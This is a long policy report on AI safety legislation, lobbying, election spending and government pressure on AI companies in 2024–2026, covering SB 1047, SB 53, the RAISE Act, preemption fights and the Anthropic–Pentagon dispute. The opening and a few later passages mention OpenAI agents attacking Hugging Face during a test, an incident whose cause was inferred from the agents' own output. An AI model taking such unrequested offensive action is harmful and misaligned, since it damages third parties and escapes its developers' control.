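The investigators who examined the Hugging Face attack saw only what OpenAI agreed to show them. A California bill, SB 1047, would have given independent auditors a legal right, starting in January 2026, to see large developers' unredacted safety records, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Since then, opponents have stopped few of the best-known safety bills. More often, they have had the strictest requirements removed before a bill passed, then asked the federal government to override the rest.

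### What SB 1047 required

Senator Scott Wiener's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024) covered AI models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and more than $100 million of computing to train. Before training, the developer had to secure the model against theft, publish a safety plan and be able to shut the model down promptly. Before release, the developer had to test whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

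The standard throughout was "reasonable care", which courts already apply in negligence cases. A company that tested carefully and still missed a danger could have complied. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model that took $100 million of computing to train, the maximum penalties were $10 million and $30 million.

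Three advocacy groups, including the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, sponsored the bill. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* lists the technology lobby Chamber of Progress and a coalition of industry associations among the bill's early opponents. The Senate still passed an early version by 32 votes to 1, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024). Opposition grew over the summer, when Andreessen Horowitz, the large AI companies and several Democratic members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, came out against the bill.

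In August legislators made several concessions, some at Anthropic's request. They dropped a planned new agency, replaced criminal penalties for perjury with civil ones, and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Most of the large opponents still opposed the bill after these changes.

### Claims that people could check

Some venture capital firms spread the claim that the bill would send start-up founders to jail. Early drafts required certain statements under penalty of perjury, but perjury means lying deliberately, so a founder who failed to foresee a misuse would not have committed it. The August amendments removed even that basis for the claim.

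The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li warned in *Fortune* that the bill's "kill switch" would hurt open-source developers, who would worry that a program they had downloaded might be shut down. But the bill defined a full shutdown as covering only copies that the original developer controlled, so the shutdown requirement did not apply to copies that other people had downloaded to their own computers.

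Some news reports also made the bill sound stricter than it was. The attorney general could have sued only over a violation of the bill's duties, not over harm alone, but Michigan Public (2024) told listeners that the bill would have made companies legally liable for harms caused by AI models.

The opponents' concern about open-weight models was sounder, because the bill required developers to consider what a modified copy of a model might do. OpenAI predicted that the bill would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. That prediction can no longer be tested, but a company could not have escaped the bill just by moving its offices, because the bill applied to developers doing business in the state.

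Safety advocates often point out that AI models are "black boxes", meaning that nobody can follow how they reach their answers. In 2023, Andreessen Horowitz claimed in written evidence to a House of Lords inquiry into large language models that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue".

The firm's claim was false. Researchers could explain small parts of some models, but nobody could explain how a whole large model produced its answers. In April 2025 Amodei was still writing that developers did not understand how their own systems worked. If the firm had been right, METR's investigators could have looked inside OpenAI's agents to learn why they attacked Hugging Face, instead of inferring the reason from what the agents wrote. Legislators who believed the claim would have had less reason to require testing.

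### Newsom's reasons

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Governor Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected mainly that the bill singled out models for their size and cost, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also complained that it applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model.

Developers keep learning to get more ability out of less computing, so any fixed threshold will become outdated. That is a reason to cover more models, not none, or to update the threshold, which the bill required a state agency to do every year from 2027. The complaint about basic uses is weaker still, because a model that can help someone build a weapon can do so even if most customers use it to write emails.

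Newsom's later conduct also suggests that the objection about size was not his only reason for the veto. On September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto, he signed SB 53, another Wiener bill. It uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ calculations and puts its heaviest duties on companies with large revenues, so it is at least as focused on large developers as SB 1047 was. Between the veto and the signing, a working group that Newsom had convened published its recommendations, which made it politically safer for him to sign a bill. But the bills differ most obviously in what they require.

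### From SB 1047 to SB 53

| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Publish one that meets a standard of reasonable care | Publish one and follow it; the company sets the standard | Softened |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No such ban | Dropped |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | No such duty | Dropped |
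| Independent audit | Every year from 2026 | Company describes how it uses outside assessors | Dropped |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Softened |
| Whistleblowers | Protects employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Protects employees who handle serious safety risks | Softened |
| Penalties | Up to 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | Up to $1 million per violation | Softened |
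| Cloud companies | Must identify customers who buy enough computing to train a covered model | No such duty | Dropped |
| Oversight | Nine-member Board of Frontier Models | Annual advice from the Department of Technology | Dropped |
| Public computing cluster | Planned | Planned | Kept |

As signed, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) did add some duties. It requires a report with each new frontier model, and large developers must send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. It also makes a company's safety plan binding, so a developer can be fined for breaking it. The drawback is that a vague plan contains fewer commitments to enforce.

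Wiener started with a much narrower bill this time, and opponents still got it narrowed further. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists changes that legislators made "to address opposition concerns". They removed independent audits that would have begun in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and took contractors out of the whistleblower protections. They also limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that had caused harm.

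That last change could matter in a case like the Hugging Face attack. SB 1047 would have required developers to report behaviour that no user had requested, or a critical failure of their controls, if it demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. An attack that hurt nobody would most likely have to qualify under a separate clause about models that deceive their developers. That clause excludes tests designed to elicit the deception, and whether a hacking test is such a test is open to dispute.

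The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed SB 53 even after most of these changes, although the committee noted that some groups might not have had time to update their positions.

### New York, Colorado and Utah

New York's RAISE Act went through a similar process. The legislature passed it in June 2025 with a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) shows that New York's penalties were then higher than California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to bring it closer to SB 53, while an industry-backed political committee was campaigning against its sponsor, Alex Bores. The changes removed the ban and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting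 incidents, compared with the 15 days California normally allows.

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 dealt with discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending, and had little to do with losing control of AI. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over it. On May 14, 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on giving people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) complained that the replacement removed many important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The lawsuits probably added pressure, but Polis had asked for changes when he signed the original act, and legislators had already postponed it once.

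The cause of a bill's failure is easier to see in Utah, where the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed a bill much like SB 53, with added rules to protect children. It cleared a state House committee without dissent. On February 12, 2026, the White House told the Utah Senate's Republican leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill died in the Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Fiefia later defeated a sitting state senator in a primary, by 69.5 percent to 30.5. He plans to bring the bill back.

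Other states passed laws despite the pressure. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law even though the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, had asked for a veto, and Illinois enacted a frontier safety law.

### Attempts to override the states

Opponents of state rules have also sought preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Matt Schruers, who heads CCIA, argues that conflicting definitions and duties burden companies that operate nationwide, especially small ones (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). This worry is reasonable for AI laws in general but weaker for frontier safety laws, because only California, New York and Illinois had them by autumn 2026.

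CCIA's chief economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue, which depends on his assumption that preemption would speed up AI adoption. Critics of preemption would dispute that assumption.

The first serious attempt to block state AI laws was a ten-year moratorium attached to the 2025 budget bill. Senator Ted Cruz tied it to federal broadband money to satisfy a rule that such bills must concern spending or revenue. States that regulated AI companies heavily would have lost access to a $500 million fund for AI development. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium on July 1, 2025. Senators were less united than the margin suggests, since Cruz himself voted for removal once he knew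 he would lose, but several Republicans had sincerely objected to the moratorium.

That November, Republican leaders tried again to preempt state AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). They hoped to put preemption into the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Democrats resisted, and so did several Republican lawmakers and governors. In early December the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, conceded that the defence bill "wasn't the best place for this to fit" (Broadband Breakfast, 2025, *Scalise*).

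Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. The order created a Justice Department task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. It also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from receiving some of their remaining broadband money, which totaled about $21 billion across all states. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but the threat of a lawsuit or lost funding may persuade a state not to pass one.

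In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The White House's framework opposed a new federal body to regulate AI but left states free to enforce general laws that protect children and consumers (Lennett, 2026, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*). In July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) argued in a proposed policy statement that federal law already overrides conflicting state laws, such as Colorado's original act. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement mainly explains how an agency interprets the law, so judges could disagree with it. By late November 2026, neither the task force nor the FTC's theory had produced a court ruling.

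### Ceilings and floors

Federal preemption can set a floor or a ceiling for state laws. The federal minimum wage is a floor, because states may require employers to pay more but not less. If Congress gave AI companies 15 days to report a safety incident, a floor would leave New York's 72-hour deadline in place, while a ceiling would replace it with the 15-day one.

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would have put a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies build AI. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, said the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Fiefia and 202 other state lawmakers signed a letter against the freeze.

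In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier safety rules as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would also bar states from imposing new requirements on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the bill's targets.

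But the bill's own requirements were strict. It would restore several duties that opponents had removed in California, including a yearly independent audit. The largest developers would also have to give licensed outside assessors continuing access to their records. The Commerce Department could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, initially for up to 90 days. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, so a month-long breach might cost $30 million, compared with $1 million in California. A safety advocate could reasonably accept the loss of three state laws in exchange for these provisions.

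The exchange would be riskier if Congress then failed to update the law, because the states couldn't fill the gaps. One gap is that the bill, as summarised, would let officials raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If developers learned to train dangerous models with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations, the law wouldn't cover them. Newsom objected to SB 1047 for the same reason.

On November 19, after the Democrats had won the midterm elections, Trahan proposed changing the bill's ceiling on state laws to a floor, so that it would override only weaker state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Obernolte had not agreed to the change and that Trahan might go ahead without him. A floor would give safety advocates most of what they want but give companies little relief from differing state rules, so it would remove much of the industry's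 reason to support the bill.

### Europe

Lobbying over the EU's AI Act began before ChatGPT existed. In 2022 OpenAI told European officials that a general-purpose system such as GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself and should not face the rules written for uses such as hiring. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy went further and proposed that makers of general-purpose models regulate themselves through codes of conduct. The French start-up Mistral had lobbied for lighter regulation.

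They got only part of what they wanted. The final Act doesn't automatically classify general-purpose models as high-risk, but it requires developers of the most capable ones to assess and reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. It presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. A code of practice published in July 2025 gives companies a way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused, saying that it went beyond the Act. Meta must still comply with the Act itself.

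That month the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause. In November the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk uses by up to 16 months. The companies' campaign may have helped, but the Commission also had a practical reason, since the technical standards companies needed to comply were late. The proposal did not delay the duties on the most capable models. In both Europe and Colorado, the rules that opponents did most to postpone or weaken covered everyday decisions on jobs and credit. Critics such as Gebru want governments to put the harms from such decisions first.

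### How sure one can be about the cause

The evidence that opposition affected legislation is strongest for California's SB 53, because a legislative committee recorded both the changes and the reason for them. The evidence is nearly as strong for Utah, where a bill that had met no dissent in committee died after the White House attacked it. It is weaker for New York, because although industry had been asking the governor to copy California, the governor had several reasons to do so, including the convenience of having similar rules.

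The opposition's effect on the SB 1047 veto is harder to judge. Newsom had heard months of lobbying, and his stated reason for the veto fits poorly with his signing of SB 53, so the opposition likely influenced him. But he also boasted that California had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he might have vetoed a strict bill without any lobbying. It is safer to say that opponents raised the chance of a veto than that they caused it.

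There is more of a pattern in what opponents removed. The provisions dropped in California were the ban on releasing dangerous models, the compulsory audits and the oversight board, each of which would have let somebody outside the company decide, or at least check, whether a model was safe enough. The provisions that survived there mostly concerned disclosure: published plans, incident reports and protection for some whistleblowers. According to SB 53, the major developers were already publishing safety plans voluntarily, so opponents gave up relatively little by letting that duty pass.

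## Election spending for and against safety rules

Lobbyists usually start work after a legislator has introduced a bill. Election spending can have an effect earlier, by helping decide who becomes a legislator and by making sitting legislators wary of sponsoring safety bills. In the 2026 midterms, AI investors and executives tried this on a large scale, and Anthropic paid for much of the opposing campaign.

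### How Leading the Future works

In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs. A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not donate to candidates. According to Fortune (2025), the network had $100 million and planned to support AI-friendly candidates in both parties and oppose politicians it saw as holding the industry back. The network wants light regulation and a single federal framework that overrides stricter state laws.

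Four people gave $75 million of the $80.8 million that the Leading the Future network's super PACs reported raising. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of a project that tracks federal filings, lists $25 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and another $25 million from Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna.

The lead committee funds Think Big, which spends on Democratic races, and American Mission, which spends on Republican ones. In October 2026, a third arm, Building the Future, started running ads for candidates who favour data centres. The network's nonprofit, Build American AI, campaigns against strict AI rules and doesn't have to name its donors. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) cites The Intercept's finding that the network routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, which a watchdog says breaks disclosure rules. The super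 PACs denied wrongdoing when Bloomberg (2026) covered a transparency complaint in May.

Leading the Future copied this design from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, and shares a strategist with it. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) describes how an industry builds a huge fund, uses it to punish candidates who favour rules it dislikes, and gives generously to possible allies in both parties. In 2026 Fairshake set out to make an example of Representative Al Green of Texas, who lost the primary election to choose his party's candidate. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also reported that redistricting had pushed Green into a race against another sitting Democrat, so crypto money may not have decided the result. But the threat can still work if other politicians believe it did.

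People on both sides think the spending was meant partly as a deterrent. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said that Leading the Future wanted to "intimidate" lawmakers out of regulating the industry, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. Adam Kovacevich, whose trade group Chamber of Progress opposed both SB 1047 and SB 53, said such spending is partly about "sending a signal to other politicians" (Rogelberg 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*). If attacking one legislator keeps others from sponsoring similar bills, the group doesn't have to pay for campaigns against them too.

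### Public First

Former members of Congress Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, announced a rival network, Public First, in November 2025. It wants stronger AI safeguards and opposes federal attempts to freeze state laws without adequate federal protections. It has the same structure as Leading the Future, with one super PAC for Democrats (Jobs and Democracy), one for Republicans (Defending Our Values) and a nonprofit, Public First Action, that doesn't have to disclose its donors.

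Anthropic had given the nonprofit $40 million by August 2026, according to Jenkins's *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (2026). Amodei himself gave the network another $1 million. Sledge reports that Anthropic barred the use of its donation on elections. Even so, if Anthropic's money pays for other work, more of the other donors' money is free for elections. In the second quarter of 2026 alone, the nonprofit sent nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. Both networks therefore depend heavily on people or companies that the rules would affect.

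### The November results

NDTV Profit reports that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million on the midterms, and that 41 of the 48 congressional candidates it backed (85 percent) won, with two races still uncalled at the time. Public First said it spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates (59 percent) won.

The comparison is a poor measure of influence, because Leading the Future put much of its money into safe seats. If a group backs 40 candidates who each have a 98 percent chance of winning without its help, about 39 will win even if its ads persuade no voters. Sledge found that, by late October, only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general elections.

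Primaries are a better place to look for influence, since the winner of the dominant party's primary in a safe district almost always takes the seat. Leading the Future's candidates won the first three primaries it entered, all in Republican seats, after it spent at least $500,000 on each. But Kovacevich pointed out that AI super PACs mostly back incumbents, who usually win anyway. When the network entered three more Republican primaries, Trump had already endorsed two of its candidates, according to Fox News. Money could plausibly have mattered in one North Carolina race, where Representative Valerie Foushee narrowly survived a primary challenge with about $1.6 million of help from Public First.

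*Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) lists the closest general elections, with vote shares from the first counts.

| Race | Leading the Future's candidate | Public First's candidate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Darline Graham (R), $4.8 million | – | Graham lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
| Montana, 1st House district | Aaron Flint (R), $590,000 | – | Flint lost, 45.7% to 51.5% |
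| North Carolina, 1st House district | Laurie Buckhout (R), over $500,000 | – | Buckhout lost, 46.8% to 50.1% |
| Florida, 25th House district | Jared Moskowitz (D), $260,000 | Scott Singer (R), $857,000 | Moskowitz won, 51.5% to 46.4% |
| Nebraska, Senate | – | Pete Ricketts (R), $274,000 | Ricketts won, 50.3% to 43.7% |

Leading the Future won only one of its four races here. Its three losing candidates were all Republicans, as was Public First's losing candidate, in a terrible year for the party. The results in these races follow party more closely than positions on AI.

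### The New York primary

The networks' biggest contest was the June Democratic primary for a safe seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, the state legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores finished a close second to Micah Lasher, another state legislator, who won with 39 percent of the vote.

Leading the Future's main target had lost the race for Congress, but it is doubtful that the network's money decided the result. Lasher was already the favourite and had $10 million of support from Michael Bloomberg, the city's former mayor. The result also did little for the network's agenda, because Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and wanted a moratorium on building data centres. In his victory speech he told the AI companies that he would not take his cues from them.

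The attack may even have helped Bores. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for safety laws, said Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. Calvin told Axios, for *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, that the backlash had brought Bores within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin has an interest in saying so, and the millions spent in Bores's favour must also have helped. Nobody can say how Bores would have done if neither network had spent money on the race.

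The attack had clearer consequences for fundraising. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports that $20 million of the group's total arrived in ten days around the primary, which the organisers attributed to anger at the industry's spending. After many OpenAI employees objected, Brockman later backed out of giving Leading the Future a further $25 million, three times what the network had spent attacking Bores. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic funder, also said he would not donate again.

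### The South Carolina Senate race

Leading the Future was much more cautious after New York. It spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and had just over $20 million left at the end, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). It took one large risk, backing Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and beat her by more than four points.

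*Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) reported Carson's conclusion that "being pro-data center can't help you". The race is weak evidence for that. Building the Future arrived in the final weeks, when Graham already looked likely to struggle, so her defeat shows that $4.8 million was not enough to save her, but not that the group's support hurt her. Democrats also won that night in Texas and Ohio. CBS News (2026) described the election as a referendum on Trump, and its exit polls found voters unhappy about prices and their own finances.

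### Why the totals differ

News outlets give very different sums for the same campaigns, mostly because they count different things.

| Amount | Whose money | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| More than $140 million | Leading the Future | What the network said in April it had raised |
| $80.8 million | Leading the Future | What its super PACs reported raising |
| At least $54 million | Leading the Future | Its spending on the midterms |
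| $37.3 million | Leading the Future | Reported spending for or against named federal candidates |
| More than $63 million | Public First | Its own figure for the midterms |
| $23.3 million | Public First | Reported spending for or against named federal candidates, to late October |
| $79 million | All AI super PACs | Spending on 68 House and Senate seats |

The $37.3 million figure fits the other reports. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* cites TechCrunch's figure of $27.38 million for Leading the Future's spending on primaries. Adding about $10 million for the general election gives almost the same total. The higher figure of $54 million probably includes state races and issue advertising. Public First's $63 million is harder to check because the group supplied it. It probably includes gifts to other committees, such as $3 million for one that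 supported Scott Wiener, who wrote California's safety bills.

The New York totals differ for similar reasons. Citation Needed's *Public First* lists $13.2 million in spending for Bores by Jobs and Democracy, more than half of the network's reported candidate spending. Adding the $8.1 million spent against him gives Sledge's total of $21.3 million. Rogelberg's $27 million also includes spending by other groups that supported Bores. In South Carolina, a report of just over $2 million for Graham counted only American Mission's spending. Later filings raised the combined total from $4.8 million to $5.2 million.

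### Where voters stood

Most Americans distrust AI. In an October AP-NORC poll, 64 percent said it was developing too fast (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). In an ABC, Washington Post and Ipsos poll that month, 57 percent said AI was bad for society and 42 percent said it was good (Political Wire, 2026, *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society*). In NBC's exit poll, two thirds of voters expected AI to do society more harm than good.

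Far fewer people vote mainly on the issue. Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* cites a New York Times/Siena poll in which under 1 percent named AI and data centres as their most important issue, and a Gallup poll that ranked them tenth out of eleven. Although Cato favours light regulation, it also reports that 55 percent of Ohio voters and 57 percent of Texas voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. These findings are compatible, because someone who cares most about the cost of living can still count AI as a major factor.

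Voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, more than half of them in Ohio. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* found that most Republicans also didn't want one nearby. But earlier CBS polling traced this scepticism partly to worries about the environment and resources. Someone who votes against a data centre because of its water use may have no view on whether companies should test their models for dangerous abilities.

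### Policy, deterrence and attention

The spending has had little visible effect on policy so far. Leading the Future's main goal is a federal law that overrides state AI rules, and Congress had not passed one by early December 2026. Some of the candidates it helped don't share its aims. It spent more than $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida and backed state AI rules that its donors oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat who received about $1.1 million in support, wants federal guardrails.

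Public First can point to the election of Wiener and of Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law, but they have not yet passed anything in Congress either. Leading the Future's spokesman noted that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, so 41 senators can block it. The network's new allies could therefore still help it by blocking bills.

Deterrence is harder to measure, because a bill that a legislator is too afraid to introduce leaves no record. The known cases mostly suggest defiance, but reporters tend to notice the politicians who speak up. Lasher promised to pursue regulation after watching what happened to Bores, and Doug Fiefia won his primary in Utah while attacking AI money. Governor Hochul agreed to weaken the RAISE Act while Leading the Future was campaigning against Bores, though she had other reasons. A better test would compare legislators vulnerable to a primary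 challenge with similar colleagues in secure seats, to see whether the vulnerable ones sponsored fewer AI bills after August 2025.

Any such effect is most likely in state legislatures, where campaigns are cheaper and most American safety laws have started. Jenkins reports that more than $20 million of AI money had gone to state races by August, mostly from Meta and Google, and that Meta-funded super PACs were prepared to spend $65 million. Researchers who catalogued the AI super PACs' federal and state ads found that most of the ads didn't discuss AI. Such ads can't change many voters' minds about regulation, but the legislators they target will know who paid for them.

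The spending drew attention to AI, at least in New York, where the attack made Bores nationally known. In a survey by Blue Rose Research, AI had gained more in importance than any other issue but still ranked 29th of 39. Bores therefore overstated its prominence when he said the race had shown that a supposedly minor issue was "at the forefront". A fight over one Manhattan seat can explain only a little of AI's rise. Data centres and a series of AI-enabled cyberattacks gave voters elsewhere more direct reasons to pay attention.

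## Government and legal pressure on institutes, companies and campaigners

Opponents of AI safety work can sometimes act without a new law or a friendly legislator. A government can change what its own institute does, cancel a company's contracts or demand its records, and a company can use a lawsuit to demand records from its critics. All of this happened in 2025 and 2026. Some actions were responses to what an organisation had said or done about safety, but others had little to do with its views on safety.

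### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

Trump's repeal of Biden's executive order in January 2025 ended the compulsory reporting of safety tests. The US AI Safety Institute remained open, but its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February. According to news reports that month, layoffs of recent hires at its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, might remove much of its staff. The institute was already small because Congress had given it about $10 million for 2024.

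In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. The institute had never had the power to limit anyone. It couldn't block a model, and it relied on voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test theirs. The new name mattered less than the end of compulsory reporting. Lutnick was plainly attacking safety as a cause, but he kept much of the institute's work, and CAISI's new instructions still included checking whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons.

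Britain had dropped the word "safety" four months earlier, when it renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said the institute would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. Critics most concerned with present harms therefore had more reason to object than people who fear losing control of AI. The institute's researchers continued to study AI scheming, as "Lessons from a Chimp", by Summerfield and colleagues, shows.

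### The return of government testing

In spring 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 companies early access to Mythos, a model so good at finding ways to break into software that the government considered it a national security risk. The White House opposed the company's plan to extend access to about 120 companies. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the government early access to their models for review by CAISI. National Law Review describes the tests as unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. It also reports that Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, compared a possible government clearance system to the Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines.

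Platformer called this the revival of an idea that Trump's officials had mocked. That is a fair description of the testing, but the new agreements were voluntary, and CAISI resumed its work without the legal duty that once supported it.

In June the Commerce Department put export restrictions on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company switched both off for all customers to be sure of complying, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The department later lifted the restrictions. Export controls are usually meant to keep capable technology away from rival countries, so these restrictions are poor evidence that the government is hostile to safety work.

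On September 29, 2026, two weeks after Trump called the danger from AI a hoax, he and the companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before they have standards to apply.

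A year before the accord, opponents of California's SB 53 got compulsory audits removed from the bill. The accord brings audits back as a promise, without the fines a state can impose on a company that breaks the law.

### How a contract dispute became a national security case

Anthropic and the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, quarrelled over the terms on which the military could use Claude. Defence and intelligence agencies had been using the model since 2024 under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Judge Rita Lin found in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that these limits had caused no alarm at first. While they were in force, the department gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement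 worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the department demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that the lawmakers who wrote surveillance law had not anticipated what AI makes possible. He offered to help the department switch suppliers if it disagreed.

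On February 24, 2026, Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Lin thought these threats were hard to reconcile. A supplier can be both indispensable and unreliable, but a government that truly suspected a supplier of sabotage would be unlikely to force it to keep supplying.

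Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, even on non-military work. On March 3 Hegseth signed formal designations under two laws.

The government's written case was a four-page memo in which Emil Michael, the department's research chief, warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. In Lin's court, the government largely abandoned this argument because Anthropic showed that it could not access, alter or shut down a model once the department was running it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI "black box". On March 4, the morning after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract, writing "I think we are very close here".

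### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts, and by the end of September it had won one case and lost the other.

| | Section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who might pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit, an appeals court |
| Decision | August 27: unlawful | September 25: lawful, by two votes to one |
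| Does the supplier have to mean harm? | Yes | No |
| Did the government retaliate for speech? | Yes | No |
| Result | Permanent injunction against the designation and related orders | The Pentagon may exclude Anthropic from its systems and contracts |

The two laws' different wording explains much of the disagreement. Congress wrote Section 3252 for hostile actors who might sabotage military systems, and Lin found that Anthropic was not one. The second law covers anyone who might sabotage a system, extract data from it "or otherwise manipulate" it. The D.C. Circuit majority concluded that the way Anthropic trained Claude could hamper military operations even if the company never touched the model afterwards, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the second law, like the first,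 required malice, as Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains.

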